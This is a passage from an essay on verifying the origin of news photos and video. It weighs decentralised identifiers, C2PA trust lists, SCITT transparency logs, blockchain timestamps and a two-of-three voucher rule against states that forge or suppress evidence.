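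Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) are supposed to avoid this dependence. A DID is a string of text that leads to a public key. In the simplest type, did:jwk, the string contains the key itself, so anyone can create one in seconds without permission. Another type, did:web, leads to a file on a website, so whoever controls the domain controls the identity. It therefore depends on domain registries and web CAs, which governments can also pressure.

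Suppose a photographer in A creates a did:jwk identifier and signs 40 pictures with it over two years. A reader in B can verify that the same key signed all 40. If other evidence has since confirmed many of them, the reader has some reason to take a 41st picture signed with that key seriously, even without knowing who the photographer is. No authority could have prevented her from building this record.

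The signatures do not prove her name. A's intelligence agency can create another identifier, describe it as hers and sign a fake, and that signature will verify too. To tell the two apart, the reader needs somebody who knows which identifier is hers. A press association might sign a verifiable credential, a digital statement about the holder of an identifier. But the reader then has to know the association's key and trust the association, so the chain again ends at a list that somebody compiled. Anyone who obtains her key can also add to her record of 40 pictures. If the police seize her phone and can unlock it, they can sign the 41st picture themselves.

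The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* warns that accepting self-issued identifiers as trusted "would let an attacker assert any identity". The initiative's software therefore trusts no aggregator until whoever configures the validator adds one to a list, which is empty by default. This precaution is sensible, and it leaves the choice to the company that builds the validator. An unlisted aggregator also does not lower the grade of the picture itself, so a forgery with a genuine camera signature could be graded Trusted while the name attached to it was unverified. A careless display might show the grade and the name side by side.

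Identifying people can also endanger them. The World Privacy Forum notes that C2PA's own study of possible harms includes the enforced suppression of speech, and a government could plausibly demand an identity assertion on every upload. Perry and Scouten describe a proposal for a later version of the identity specification that would help. The camera would create a separate key for every picture and keep a private record of which key belonged to which picture. The photographer could later prove that she took one picture without revealing that she took any others, though the record would be dangerous if the police found it first.

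Under IPTC's simpler approach, a newspaper can check the photographer's identity itself, remove all earlier provenance data, and sign the picture in its own name. This protects the source, but readers lose the camera's signature and have only the newspaper's word, which a reader in A who regards every newspaper in B as hostile may not trust.

### Public logs of signatures

Certificate Transparency lets website owners check public logs for false certificates. The Internet Engineering Task Force has extended the idea to other signed statements under the name SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design.

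The standard's examples all come from software, but it would also suit camera certificates:

1. A CA signs a statement that a certain key belongs to a certain camera, and submits it to a log.
2. The log's operator checks the signature, applies its published admission policy and adds the statement.
3. The operator returns a receipt, a signed proof that the entry is in the log. The camera stores the receipt and includes it with each picture.
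4. The validator checks the receipt, which it can do offline, and rejects a certificate without a receipt from a log it trusts.
5. Camera makers search the log for certificates in their names.

In the case of the burned village, the agency in A would have to enter the certificate for its false camera in a public log before any such validator accepted the picture. The maker would find a camera it had never built and could publish the entry, which bears the CA's signature. Without a log, the maker might learn of the false certificate only if somebody sent it the picture.

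If the maker checks the log once a day, the picture can circulate as Trusted for a day before the false entry is discovered, and longer if validators are slow to remove the CA. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers" but makes them accountable. That may not deter a government that expects to win a war before it is held to account. A camera maker based in A may also be ordered not to report the false entry.

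A log could go further and record every picture. Even with a trillion pictures, a proof would need only about 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes with SHA-256. Privacy is a harder problem than size. The operator could store just the hashes, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that the pattern of entries can still reveal the order in which people signed and uploaded things. A's police could compare the time of an entry with phone traffic near a demonstration.

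None of these alternatives is ready for use in cameras. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which defines the interface between programs and a log, was still a draft in May 2026.

### When two states run rival logs

SCITT allows several operators to record the same statement in their own logs, and a camera can carry a receipt from each. The validator decides which operators to trust.

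If A and B each run a log, B's validators would probably require a receipt from B's log. This would protect viewers in B fairly well, because the agency could deceive them only by entering a false certificate in B's log, where the camera maker and B's investigators could find it. Viewers in A would not have this protection if A's validators required only a receipt from A's log.

A's operator might also keep two versions of its log, one for foreign auditors and another for people at home, which engineers call equivocation. Each version has its own top hash, so anyone who obtains signed proofs from both and compares them can show that the operator lied. If A blocks most foreign traffic, the best chance of making that comparison might be for a traveller to carry a picture and its receipt across the border, where an auditor could find that the receipt does not match the version B saved.

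Rival logs create two further problems:

- An operator can refuse entries. During a war, B might decline every camera certified in A, including those of people who photograph A's crimes. The standard requires each operator to record its admission policy in the log itself, so outsiders could see such a rule, but they could not overturn it.
- An operator can remove entries. If a thief steals a log's key, the standard lets the operator go back to a point before the theft and start again. A's government could invent a theft and use it to erase an inconvenient week.

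The logs would also not settle what happened in the village. A's ministry could record a signed statement that the picture is genuine, and B's could record one that it is fake. Both logs would be accurate, because each records only that a ministry made its statement.

### What a blockchain entry proves

A blockchain is a public log that many computers maintain jointly. To register a photograph, a service usually hashes the file and writes the hash to the chain. If the entry is dated 3 June at 14:05, anyone with the same file can later hash it, find the entry and conclude that the file existed by that time.

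An ordinary timestamp authority gives the same kind of evidence, but a state can order an authority in its territory to backdate its timestamps. It would have much more trouble forcing the operators of thousands of computers around the world to rewrite a shared record. This helps in disputes over a CA's end date. The shared record would also help if a signature algorithm failed, provided enough people had saved copies of the chain beforehand. The protection depends on who runs the computers. If five companies in one country maintain the whole chain, a court there can give orders to all of them.

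The entry does not prove where the file came from. If A's agency generates the burning village at 13:00 and registers it at 13:05, the entry is still accurate. Someone who copies a photographer's picture can register it before she does, so the chain shows the thief's entry first. A picture also stops matching its entry once a social platform has compressed it.

Starling Lab, a research centre at Stanford University and the University of Southern California, has used this technique for evidence of war crimes. In 2022 it sent material on attacks on schools in Kharkiv, Ukraine, to prosecutors at the International Criminal Court and registered the files on blockchains. The entries help rebut a claim that somebody altered the files after registration, but the court would need witnesses, satellite images or the camera to judge whether somebody staged or altered a picture before then.

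Numbers Protocol sells registration more widely. *2026/04/24 Weekly Summary Letter* (Tammy, 2026), written for the project's followers, links to its own record on the chain. Its news is mostly about C2PA. IPTC's signing tool for WordPress had passed the Conformance Program, and a company called Irdeto had won approval for the C2PA list. Even a blockchain project evidently considers a place on that list important. Readers who follow the link to the letter's record also rely on whoever runs the page that looks up and explains the entry, unless they can read the chain themselves.

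IPTC tells publishers that they do not need a blockchain. That is right for a broadcaster that wants viewers to recognise its name, since a blockchain entry does not help them do that. An archive that expects a hostile government to dispute its dates has a better reason to use a blockchain.

### Whoever ships the validator

The main objection to all these designs is that few viewers will compare trust lists, choose logs or look up identifiers. Most will accept the validator's defaults, so the company that ships it decides for them.

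Current practice supports the objection. IPTC acknowledges that most people see no Content Credentials unless they install a browser extension or visit a site that displays them. LinkedIn displays them but strips the signed manifest from the image it shows. A reader who doubts LinkedIn's result and has only that copy cannot check it with another validator, so having several trust lists does not help them.

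Experience with email encryption supports the same conclusion. PGP, a program from the 1990s, let users vouch for one another's keys without a central authority. On a web standards mailing list, the developer Manu Sporny argued for many competing lists. Chadwick (2025) replied that the world had already tried decentralised trust with PGP and "it did not work". He recommended *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, a usability study in which most participants failed to use PGP correctly.

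Sporny argued that a single keeper of a list can charge high fees and shut out competitors. He wanted each copy of the checking software to have its own list, which the user could write, take from an authority, or make by combining the two. His argument shows why a choice of lists would be good, and the software would be easy to build. But it doesn't show that ordinary people would use that choice, and few of them used PGP, which was also available to anyone who wanted it.

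Most people don't have to choose a trust list themselves, because newspapers, courts, archives and election offices check pictures on behalf of many others and can employ someone to configure a validator. A few specialists can also check the default list for everyone else. Andrew Ayer, for example, searched the public certificate logs, which ordinary browser users never did, and found improperly issued certificates that helped to end Symantec's certificate business.

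The default can also include several lists, as CAWG's rule on the IPTC list requires. This weakens C2PA's position, but CAWG then decides which lists every validator must support. The power moves to a second industry group, some of whose participants come from the same companies as C2PA's. A government could also set the default by law in its own territory, as India tried to do with its browser competition.

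The objection therefore largely holds for the public, who will see whatever their phones and platforms show them. It is much weaker for institutions such as newsrooms, which could gain from having their own rules for checking material.

### Two vouchers out of three

Suppose Harbour News, an independent agency in state A, sends a newsroom in state B a video of soldiers firing on a crowd. The newsroom wants to know whether the key that signed the video belongs to Harbour. A certificate authority in A, a press association in B and a university archive in neutral state C have each checked Harbour's identity separately and signed a credential for its key. The newsroom accepts the key if at least two of the three credentials are valid.

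Current standards allow such a rule. Under SCITT, several organisations can sign the same statement about the same item, and whoever checks the signatures can apply any policy.

The three have to vouch for the same fact. If A certified the camera, B the name and C the timestamp, only one of them would vouch for each fact, and an attacker who forged the name would face no second check on it.

As an invented example, suppose each of the three vouchers has a 5% chance of certifying a false key, independently of the others. The chance that at least two do so is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. Suppose each voucher also has a 10% chance of being unable to vouch for the real Harbour, perhaps because of sanctions or a failed server. A newsroom that required all three vouchers would reject Harbour 27% of the time, while one that required only two would reject it 2.8% of the time.

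The weak assumption is that the vouchers are independent. If all three confirmed Harbour's key by looking at its website, an attacker who took over the website for an hour could deceive them all. If B and C are close allies, one phone call between ministers might influence both.

| What happens | Valid credentials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A forger creates an identifier and calls it Harbour News | 0 | Fake rejected |
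| A orders its CA to certify a false key in Harbour's name | 1 | Fake rejected |
| A orders its CA to withdraw Harbour's credential | 2 | Genuine video accepted |
| A's CA and B's press association both withdraw under pressure | 1 | Genuine video rejected |
| A's police seize Harbour's key and sign a fake | 3 | Fake accepted |
| A orders Harbour itself to sign a fake | 3 | Fake accepted |
| Harbour is taken in by a staged scene and signs it | 3 | Fake accepted |
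| Someone breaks the algorithm that Harbour uses and forges its signature | 3 | Fake accepted |

The rule stops the compelled issuance that would have succeeded against a single list, and it prevents A from silencing Harbour through one CA. The two governments could still silence Harbour without cooperating if each had its own reason to object to the video. A would object because of what its soldiers did, and B might object because it had sold them the rifles.

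The rule also slows the response to a stolen key. After Harbour's editor escapes abroad and reports the seizure, the newsroom's software will keep accepting the fakes until two of the three vouchers withdraw their credentials. A's CA presumably won't, so B's association and C's archive must both act. The newsroom could let any one voucher suspend a key for a day while the others investigate, but A could then use its CA to suspend Harbour on the day of a massacre.

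Adding more vouchers cannot prevent the other failures, because in those cases the key really is Harbour's. CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), which grew out of a Princeton workshop, advises newsrooms not to treat such tools as definitive classifiers of "real" or "fake". An editor in B who sees three valid credentials would still call Harbour, look for other footage of the same street and ask whether the agency's staff were free to speak. If she publishes the video, her newspaper will sign it, and most of her readers will never learn which vouchers she chose.
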